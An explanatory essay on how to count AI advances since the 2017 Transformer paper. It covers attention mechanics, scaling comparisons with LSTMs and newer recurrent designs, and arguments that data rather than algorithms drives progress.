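# Whether the Transformer was one breakthrough or many, and how to count advances in AI

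## What the Transformer is and what is being counted

The Transformer is a design for neural networks, the kind of program behind most present-day AI. Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google presented it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate between languages. Most leading AI systems, including chatbots, now run on some version of the design. People who follow the field disagree about how to describe the years since 2017. Some see one breakthrough and its later development, others see a series of separate breakthroughs, and still others doubt that the Transformer itself was a single step.

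The disagreement matters partly because forecasters have begun to use the Transformer as a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to keep powerful AI from doing harm, did so in his 2023 TED talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* He expected AI companies to produce "something that's smarter than humanity" at some point, but said nobody knows how to calculate when. His "wild guess", according to a transcript, was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

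Yudkowsky did not define the size. It could mean the novelty of the design in 2017, the improvement its inventors measured that year, the computing it saved, or everything engineers have since built with it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of the history and still disagree on whether there have been zero or five steps of that size since. Yudkowsky has not insisted on a count either. The online supplement to his later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* (LLMs, or large language models, are the networks behind chatbots). The page answers "It isn't clear" and gives no number for what might be missing.

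### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns one list of numbers into another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that takes a colour photograph 100 pixels square, represented as 30,000 numbers, and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The formula consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without the nonlinear rule, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

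The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a computer works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch.

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge. Hanada's example is the phrase "Messi is greater than", which nobody can complete sensibly without knowing some football.

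Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute for their models by multiplying training time by the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), each performing 9.5 trillion operations a second, for a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Horace He's *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* gives a figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3, a more recent language model from Meta. That is about 1.7 million times as much.

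### How an LSTM reads a sentence

Before 2017 the leading networks for text were recurrent: they took in a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. In the simplest version, the summary after word t is

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_e e_t + b)

Here e_t is the list of numbers (the vector) that stands for the word, W_h, W_e and b are parameters, and σ is the bend. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so an early word can affect a late summary only through a long chain of similar multiplications, whose product tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large. Hanada puts the useful memory of a network like this at about ten steps. If a story opens with the narrator leaving home in London and ends much later with "I went back to", the network's summary may well no longer contain the information that home was London.

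The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second store, the cell state, with its own rule:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and c̃_t is the new content that could be added. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each word from that word and the previous summary. An entry whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps about 37% of its content after a hundred words; at 0.5, it keeps about a thousandth after ten. An output gate then sets how much of the cell state goes into the summary h_t. A well-trained LSTM can retain information for several hundred steps.

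The gates reduce forgetting but don't make the network faster. Computing h₃ requires h₂, which requires h₁. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, but much of it sits idle when the steps must run in order. This delay comes from the network's design rather than the task, since the whole sentence is already available during training. Engineers can process many sentences in parallel, but memory limits how many when the sentences are long.

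### Attention on three words

Attention gives each word direct access to every other word. Researchers already used it as an addition to recurrent networks; Vaswani and colleagues took out the recurrence and kept the attention. From each word's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices that it learns in training. The query of one word and the key of another fix how strongly the first draws on the second, and the value is what it draws. In full:

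Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

Suppose the network is updating "Franklin" in the sentence "Franklin studied DNA". The name could mean Rosalind or Benjamin, an ambiguity taken from Hanada. The numbers here are made up. The keys have length four, so √d is 2, and the query of "Franklin" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

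| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (10, 0) |
| studied | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |
| DNA | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |

The new vector for "Franklin" is the weighted average of the values:

0.245 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (2, 2) + 0.665 × (0, 10) = (2.63, 6.83)

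If the first number loosely represents "person" and the second "molecular biology", then "Franklin" has gained a good deal of biological meaning from the neighbouring word. In a sentence about kites, different keys and values would have moved it towards Benjamin Franklin.

The division by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "DNA" would take 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.67. Real keys are longer (64 numbers in the 2017 model) and produce larger scores, so without the division softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one word, leaving training with almost no signal about the other words.

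The calculation for "DNA" doesn't have to wait for the one for "Franklin", so a GPU does all the rows together as one matrix multiplication. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations for n words and a recurrent layer needs nd², where d is now the length of a word's vector, 512 in their smaller model. For a sentence of 50 words, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. Past 512 words it needs more, though the GPU can still do them in parallel.

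### The parts of a Transformer layer

Attention is only one part of the layer, despite the paper's title. Each layer has several copies of it, called heads, and the smaller 2017 model uses eight. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can learn to pick up different relations between words. After the heads comes a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, widening its vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowing it again. The feed-forward network has about twice as many parameters as the attention beside it.

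A residual connection around both the attention and the feed-forward network adds each part's input back to its output, so that information about the original word survives a deep stack of layers. Layer normalisation then rescales the numbers to a steady range, which makes training more efficient. Attention by itself ignores word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so the designers added to each word's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on its place in the sentence. The original model used six layers to process the source sentence (the encoder) and six to produce the translation (the decoder). Each decoder layer also has an extra round of attention to the source and a mask that hides the words still to come.

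Vaswani and colleagues varied some of these parts and scored the results in BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. Using one head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points, and cutting six layers to two lowered it by 2.1. Learned position vectors did practically as well as the sine pattern. They reported no run without residual connections, normalisation or the feed-forward network, so these trials can't show how much of the result is due to attention and how much to the other parts.

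The package has kept changing, too. By Hanada's account, most LLMs since GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) normalise the input of each part instead of its output, many recent ones encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and the GPT series dropped the encoder altogether. People still call all of these models Transformers. Keeping the name is already a decision about where one thing ends and the next begins, and anyone who wants to count advances has to make many more decisions like it.

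### What the inventors measured in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues compared two sizes of Transformer with the best translation systems of the day, some of which were ensembles, or combinations of several trained models.

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Compute, German (FLOP) | Compute, French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (Google's LSTM system) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
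| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, the base model outscored every rival after twelve hours of training, with about a third of the compute of the rival that used the least. The big model scored another point higher but used as much compute as Google's single LSTM system, so it saved compute only relative to the ensembles. In French, the base model scored below every rival in the table, but the big model outscored them all with about a fifth of the compute of the best competing single model.

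The reported scores vary slightly. The French result is 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the body, and the conference version of the abstract gives 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French. A fair reading is that the Transformer led the best earlier ensemble on German by one to two points.

On these figures, the Transformer of 2017 was a good advance in machine translation, but it is hard to see anyone using it as a unit to measure other advances. The paper gave one hint that the design would be useful more widely. With little tuning, a small Transformer scored 91.3 at parsing English grammar, close to the 91.7 of a recurrent network designed for the job. The design later spread well beyond text. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes how a Google team cut pictures into squares, by default 16 pixels on a side, and fed them like words to a nearly unchanged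 Transformer. The network, which the team presented in 2021, classified images with over 90% accuracy and quickly reached the top of the field's standard contest. So steps "the size of transformers" may be fairly common if the phrase means the gain that the inventors measured, but they are rare if it means the range of uses the design had by 2023.

### The later advances

People who argue about breakthroughs since the Transformer mostly argue about these:

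- A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its training data or its compute.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks.
- Instruction tuning trains an existing language model further on written instructions paired with good responses.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, usually with the help of a second model that predicts those preferences.
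- A diffusion model generates an image or other output by starting from noise and removing it step by step.
- Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero learn to choose moves in go or chess by playing against themselves and searching ahead.
- Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the best-known way to train them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

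Mixture-of-experts is an odd entry among "later" advances, since it was one of the rivals that the Transformer beat in 2017. Noam Shazeer worked on both. Other people's lists divide the advances differently. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the road to modern LLMs, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The Transformer and the LLM share one entry, RLHF and chatbots share another, and scaling laws have no entry.

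## The view that there was one breakthrough

One view is that the Transformer was the only breakthrough. On this view, it removed the obstacle that had kept neural networks small, and most later advances either help engineers make it bigger or steer what it does. Engineers use scaling laws to choose how large a Transformer to train for a given budget. Mixture-of-experts replaces the Transformer's feed-forward network with many such networks, so the model can hold more parameters with about the same computation per word. Instruction tuning, RLHF and RLVR further adjust the parameters of a Transformer that has already learned to predict text. RLHF would have had a much weaker model to work on if the Transformer had not been invented, while a Transformer trained only to predict text already contains most of a chatbot's knowledge.

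The other argument for one breakthrough is that the same design spread to many fields. Before 2017, a researcher who moved from text to images would normally have switched from recurrent networks to convolutional ones, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. The Google team that fed squares of a picture to a Transformer barely had to change it. OpenAI did much the same for speech in 2022 with Whisper, a Transformer trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Meta's ESM-2, a Transformer with up to 15 billion parameters, treats a protein as a sentence of amino acids. It would be easier to credit many separate inventions if a different network had won in each field. AlphaZero is an exception, since it used a convolutional network and appeared in the same year as the Transformer. People who count one breakthrough therefore have to treat game-playing as a separate line of work.

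Many people who hold this view also believe the more general *scaling hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern has set out at length on his website. According to the hypothesis, intelligence results when simple neural units and learning algorithms are applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. If that is right, the most important fact about a design is whether it keeps improving as it grows.

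### Gwern and Christiano on a world without Transformers

Gwern defended something close to the one-breakthrough view in a 2021 online argument with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, and they argued about whether any past innovation had broken that pattern. Christiano did not accept the change from LSTMs to Transformers as an example, because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". But he said he would be surprised by an innovation that made the difference between an algorithm that wasn't scaling and one that was.

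Gwern answered that this had already happened. Hardly anyone had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, he wrote, because they flounder past that size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion. He doubted that anyone could train a recurrent network that large. In his imagined history, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent "GPRNN-3", sees that it isn't working, and gives up. The large models that Google, Facebook and several Chinese groups built after GPT-3 never appear, and the field waits decades for a new approach or far cheaper computing. "We know what would've happened without Transformers: nothing," he wrote. His evidence was that no recurrent network had since done the same job.

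Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have done. He also asked which history Gwern had in mind. By 2017 researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs. Gwern could have meant a history in which nobody picked up the attention mechanism of 2014, or one in which everyone used it to connect a translation to its source but nobody thought of letting the words of one sentence attend to each other. The second version is closer to what happened, but it requires a large and well-funded field to miss a fairly natural next step for years. Christiano agreed that Transformers were "a big deal" and offered to bet on the matter.

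Christiano's logic seems right. Nobody produced a great recurrent network between 2017 and 2021, but few people had much reason to try, since the researchers best placed to do it were working on Transformers. The lack of such a network is weak evidence about what those researchers would have done without the Transformer. But Gwern's claim that recurrent networks had stopped improving can be checked against measurements, and he cited two sets of them.

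### The evidence from text

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained LSTMs on the same text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context, but worse on later ones.

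That weakness is to be expected in a network that carries a running summary forward. A bigger LSTM can store more, but it still has to select what to keep before it processes the later input that determines what it will need.

The comparison is a limited test of Gwern's claim. Parameters are not the same as compute. In another of the paper's comparisons, for example, a Transformer that reused its parameters did slightly better for its size but needed more compute per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues also gave no fitted scaling law for the LSTMs, so the idea that LSTMs flounder past 100 million parameters comes from reading a graph by eye. The effort was unequal too, since one member of the team ran the LSTM experiments while four others developed an optimised implementation of the Transformer.

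Shazeer and his co-workers had already built a larger recurrent network, with 137 billion parameters. It was a version of the mixture-of-experts system that the Transformer beat in 2017, which placed its experts between LSTM layers. Nearly all of the parameters were in the experts, though, and the network used only a few experts at a time, so its size doesn't show that the recurrent part could have grown.

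### The evidence from speech

Gwern's other source does include fitted curves. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, used 23,000 hours of voice commands that Amazon had recorded in people's homes. Their networks received the sound as 100 short lists of numbers per second and had to predict the next ten lists. The LSTM and Transformer versions shared the same input and output stages and differed only in the middle. The LSTM had layer normalisation and residual connections too, so it was a fairly modern one. For the best loss that each design could reach with compute C, they fitted

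L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, C₀ is a constant, and α is the rate at which the rest of the loss shrinks. The floor was 0.306 for both designs, which Droppo and Elibol took as a hint that it belongs to the data. The rates differed:

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | 10.9% | 12.7% |
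| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 63.5 times as much | 33.7 times as much |

The halving figures follow from the exponents, since 2 to the power 1/0.167 is 63.5 and 2 to the power 1/0.197 is 33.7. Suppose that the two designs reach the same loss with the same compute, and that the Transformer's compute then grows by a factor of r. To match the Transformer's new loss, the LSTM's compute must grow by a factor of r^(0.197/0.167), or r^1.18. The LSTM then needs r^0.18 times as much compute as the Transformer, a ratio that grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

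Gwern did this calculation for a 36,400-fold increase, roughly the gap between the acoustic models and GPT-3, and got a Transformer advantage of 6.38 (6.6 without his rounding). He found the number unimpressive and thought it was too low. The acoustic models had already reached a loss of about 0.32, so close to the floor that a better design could lower it only slightly, whereas language models were still far from their floor.

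A sixfold or sevenfold advantage would turn a $10 million training run into one costing over $60 million, which might well have put GPT-3 out of reach in 2020. But an LSTM on this curve keeps improving with more compute rather than stalling. Gwern also described the Transformer as already twice as efficient in the range tested, but the paper doesn't support that. The figures 63.5 and 33.7 describe how steeply each curve falls, so their ratio is not the compute saved at a given loss. Droppo and Elibol found the LSTM better at small sizes and wrote that the Transformer would "eventually" be more efficient if the trends continued.

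Other measurements for text support the same conclusion. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the error of recurrent language models fell along a smooth power law as they added training data. The Transformer was six months old by then, but they seem not to have used it. There are signs that LSTMs have trouble with depth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a one-layer LSTM as its baseline because a second layer gave worse results at every scale tried.

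Plain LSTMs were worse, and increasingly so as model size and text length grew, but "nothing" is too strong. More importantly, neither of Gwern's two sources reports a scaling curve for an LSTM with attention, which Christiano said people were already using. That curve would have been the most direct evidence on their disagreement.

### Networks that do without full attention

Since 2021 researchers have built several of the recurrent networks that Gwern said had not appeared. Most of them rely on a piece of algebra. Take attention and leave out the softmax. The new vector for word t is then the sum, over every word s up to t, of (q_t · k_s) v_s, where q, k and v are the query, keys and values. Instead of comparing q_t with every earlier key, the network can keep a running table

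S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

and read out S_t q_t, which gives exactly the same answer. Attention without softmax is therefore a recurrent network whose summary is a table of numbers. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and the memory needed to generate the next word doesn't grow at all. Because each update is a simple sum, with no nonlinear rule applied to the old summary, a GPU can also compute many steps together during training, as it can't with an LSTM.

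A plain running sum fills up with old material, so the newer designs let that material fade. xLSTM, from a group around Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, uses the rule S_t = f_t S_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ, which restores the forget and input gates of the 1990s. RWKV, an open project, uses a related fading sum. Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, comes from state-space models, equations that engineers use for systems that change over time. It lets each word influence how quickly the old state decays.

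In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues fitted curves for the revived LSTM and the Transformer over a wide range of sizes, a kind of test the old LSTM never had. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared Mamba's successor with a Transformer on identical data in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), and also tested a hybrid in which 7% of the layers were attention. For images, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to a purely convolutional network, NFNet, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023).

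| Design | Scale | Result against Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV (2023) | up to 14 billion parameters | about level at similar size |
| Mamba (2023) | about 3 billion parameters | level with Transformers twice its size |
| Mamba-2, Nvidia's test | 8 billion parameters, up to 3.5 trillion tokens | level or better on many tasks, worse at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, Nvidia's test | 8 billion parameters, up to 3.5 trillion tokens | better on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average |
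| xLSTM (Beck and colleagues) | 80 million to 7 billion parameters, 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens | lower loss for the same compute |
| NFNet | 4 billion labelled images, up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips | 90.4% on ImageNet, about level for similar compute |

The xLSTM result is the strongest evidence against the claim that only Transformers scale, since xLSTM is a recurrent network tested on text at far more than 100 million parameters. However, the result comes from xLSTM's designers and stops well short of the largest models. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a run with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the figure for Llama 3. Some challengers are much smaller. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, whose company Pathway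 is developing a successor. She argued that Transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". The model they discussed has 150 million parameters, close to the size at which, according to Gwern, LSTMs still performed respectably.

Nvidia's results for the pure Mamba-2 model match what Kaplan and colleagues saw in LSTMs. One test puts a phone book in the prompt and asks for one person's number. A network with a fixed-size summary must store every number in advance, because the question could be about any of them. A few attention layers solve the problem by looking back at the phone book, and the recurrent layers can do the rest efficiently.

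Companies that publish their models' parameters have adopted this division of labour. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, in which three of every four layers use a gated recurrent rule in place of ordinary attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released the next month with 48 billion parameters, has the same proportion and outscored a full-attention version trained with the same recipe. Alibaba kept the pattern in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 with 397 billion parameters. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used ordinary attention in only one layer in eight in its large model of January 2025, but returned to full attention in its M2 model that October, after finding that kinds of attention that need less computation were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

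So designers can replace most of the attention in a large language model and lose little or nothing, but replacing all of it still worsens performance on exact recall. In image recognition, replacing all of it seems to work. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that vision Transformers have a practical advantage because the same components can handle several kinds of data. The argument based on the design's spread therefore still holds, even if a specialised rival can match it in one field.

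### Substitutes built with hindsight

All these designers knew the Transformer, and many borrowed from it. The k, v and q in the xLSTM rule are attention's keys, values and queries. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear put their recurrent rule where attention used to be and keep the residual connections, the normalisation and the alternation with feed-forward networks (now mixtures of experts). *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) started from an ordinary convolutional network and changed it step by step towards a vision Transformer until it was competitive with one. It would be odd to treat such a network as proof that the field could have done without the Transformer.

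NFNet borrowed the least, since it descends from the residual networks of 2015, which also gave the Transformer its residual connections. But Smith and colleagues knew, as nobody did in 2015, that vision Transformers had kept improving when trained on billions of images, so it was worth spending a comparable amount on a convolutional network. Gwern's imaginary OpenAI gives up after one disappointing $10 million run, but a team that has seen another design succeed at the same scale has good reason to fix the problem and try again.

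Gwern's later writing treats the design as less special. In *You Could've Invented Transformers* he proposes a tutorial that arrives at it by small steps. It begins with counts of short word sequences, then replaces the words with learned vectors. Next come convolutions that slide over the text, networks that mix all positions with fixed weights, and convolutions whose weights depend on the words. Queries, keys and values follow, which he calls the trickiest step. By the end the Transformer looks to him like "a fancier MLP", an elaborate version of the plain feed-forward network. He calls this an "imaginary history" and writes that the real inventors got there by a huge amount of trial and error. Two of his steps, the fixed-weight mixer and the word-dependent convolution, came from papers published after the Transformer, in 2021 and 2019, so the path is much easier to see in hindsight. The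 tutorial makes the Transformer look less miraculous, but it doesn't show when somebody would have reached it.

Work from before June 2017 is better evidence of what would have happened without the Transformer, and some of it appears in the Transformer paper's comparison table. A month before that paper, a team at Facebook published ConvS2S, a convolutional translation model. It had no recurrence, trained in parallel, and used residual connections and an attention step in every decoder layer. If Google had published nothing that summer, the field would still have had a strong translation system without the LSTM's main handicap on a GPU, and a rival laboratory with good reason to improve it. A delay in progress seems much more likely than a plateau, though nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

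Another argument for the Transformer's special status is that it has lasted. Darcey, a graduate student in language processing, wrote that if slightly better designs were easy to find, somebody would have found them by now. But the Transformer seems to have lasted partly because switching is difficult. Engineers have spent years fitting their software, chips and habits to it, so a slightly better design may not be worth adopting. The hybrids are an example. Forms of attention that need less computation had existed since about 2020, but large laboratories mostly ignored them until long prompts and long chains of reasoning made full attention computationally demanding.

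Someone who still wants to count one breakthrough can accept all this by describing the breakthrough more broadly, as the discovery that a network can train on a whole sequence in parallel and still make good use of information from much earlier in it. The Transformer did this first at scale, and xLSTM, Mamba and the hybrids do it in other ways. But under this description ConvS2S is arguably an early example too, so the breakthrough can no longer be credited to a single paper or given a clear date.

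## The view that there were several breakthroughs of different kinds

Even described that broadly, the breakthrough concerns only how a network takes in a sequence, not what the network learns from or what training rewards it for. People who count several breakthroughs are mostly thinking of changes to those other two things.

### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

Jack Morris, a language model researcher, listed four breakthroughs in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay published by Freethink. He matched each with a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before.

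| Breakthrough | Morris's landmark | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 | ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures |
| Transformers and language models | the 2017 paper, then Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT in 2018 | text from the web |
| RLHF | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | people's judgements of which text is good |
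| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an output |

The dates are loose. Morris gives 2022 for RLHF only "to my knowledge", and researchers had in fact published the method in 2017.

He argues that the methods behind all four were old. AlexNet and the early language models learned by matching known answers, using a measure of error that goes back to Claude Shannon in the 1940s. RLHF and reasoning use reinforcement learning, which he traces to methods from 1992. Each breakthrough instead opened up a new source of data, and researchers then rushed to collect the rest of it. He therefore expects the next breakthrough to come from video or robots' sensors, and doubts that it will come from a new kind of network.

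A count of four breakthroughs is consistent with a title that denies there are new ideas if a breakthrough means opening a source of data, no matter who had the idea or when. But that definition makes the Transformer's place on the list doubtful. Morris writes that without it the field might have settled for LSTMs or state-space models. If that is right, the breakthrough was learning from the web, and the Transformer was one of several ways to do it.

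As evidence, he cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it roughly matched a BERT-like Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any network can learn from it. James Betker of OpenAI had gone further in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. Betker wrote that pretty much every model trained on the same data ends up at the same point, given enough parameters and training time, so a model's behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else".

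The speech measurements by Droppo and Elibol partly agree with Betker, since their curves for the LSTM and the Transformer approached the same lower limit. But no network reaches that limit with finite compute, and the LSTM's curve fell towards it more slowly. Betker assumes "enough" training time, whereas the one-breakthrough view is based on how much training each network needs.

The emphasis on data helps to explain why recent progress has been uneven. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that AI had made dramatic strides in programming partly because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, whereas writing is much harder to judge. He added that programming is worth more to business customers, so companies assign more of their people to it.

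### The delays in "Datasets Over Algorithms"

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* made a similar case before the Transformer existed. For each of six famous advances, the essay compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

| Advance | Algorithm | Its age in years | Data | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model | 10 | spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
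| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | mixture-of-experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
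| DeepMind's system plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | a software collection of over 50 games | 2 |

On average, the algorithm was 18.2 years old and the dataset was 2.7 years old. The essay infers that good published algorithms often go unused until someone assembles the right data.

Six cases picked from the most publicised successes are weak evidence, and the averages depend heavily on which dates one chooses. The essay dates algorithms from their first publication but Watson's documents from their last update, although Wikipedia was ten years old by 2011. GoogLeNet owed as much to AlexNet, then two years old, as to the convolutional networks of 1989. Using Wikipedia's and AlexNet's ages instead changes the averages to 14.3 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets. The Atari system used a neural-network version of Q-learning from 2013 to play games from around 1980. Including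 those dates as well changes the averages to 10.8 and 9.7 years, which nearly closes the gap. Dating the Atari data from the games' release is debatable, since researchers needed software to train on them, but it is also debatable whether that software counts as a dataset.

Slow computers are a rival explanation for the long delays. Ilya Sutskever, who helped design AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could demonstrate them only on a very small scale, because their computers were too slow. An algorithm that needs faster computers will look old when it finally succeeds, and its dataset will look new because nobody has much reason to assemble 1.8 trillion tokens before a machine can process them.

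The 2005 case is also a problem for Morris. Twelve years before the Transformer, Google's translation system used web text with almost eighty times as many tokens as the 2020 dataset of Kaplan and colleagues. It improved translation but produced nothing like a chatbot. Compilers date from the 1950s, but nobody could use them to teach a language model to program until there was one whose programs were sometimes right. So for two of Morris's four breakthroughs, the data was available years before a method that could use it, which is the reverse of Edge's pattern.

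### How much of algorithmic progress is data

A more modest claim about data has better evidence. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of that remainder comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child drilled for one exam since birth.

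The models in this example also differ in training compute, though. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model took about 18 times as much compute to train as a Llama 2 model of equal size. Millidge conceded that he had no detailed evidence. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from.

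In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel's team compared the gains from newer data with those from newer training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change from 2019's data to 2025's gave a gain of 12.0 times, and the change in recipes gave 3.7 times.

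This is decent evidence for Millidge at small scale, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than half of what the big Transformer of 2017 used. Patel's team suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. The two gains are also less separate than the team suggest. Adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but independent gains in compute would multiply to a factor of about 44, while the yearly rate they report for both changes together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years.

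The experiment provides little evidence about the Transformer, because every recipe in it, from GPT-2 onwards, already uses one. It doesn't test Morris's claim either, because most of the collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages. The factor of 12 therefore comes largely from better filtering, and hardly any of it comes from a new source of data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel in 2026 that he would call that kind of filtering an algorithmic improvement, since researchers discover good filters by running experiments on GPUs. He and Millidge could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether to count the gain as algorithmic.

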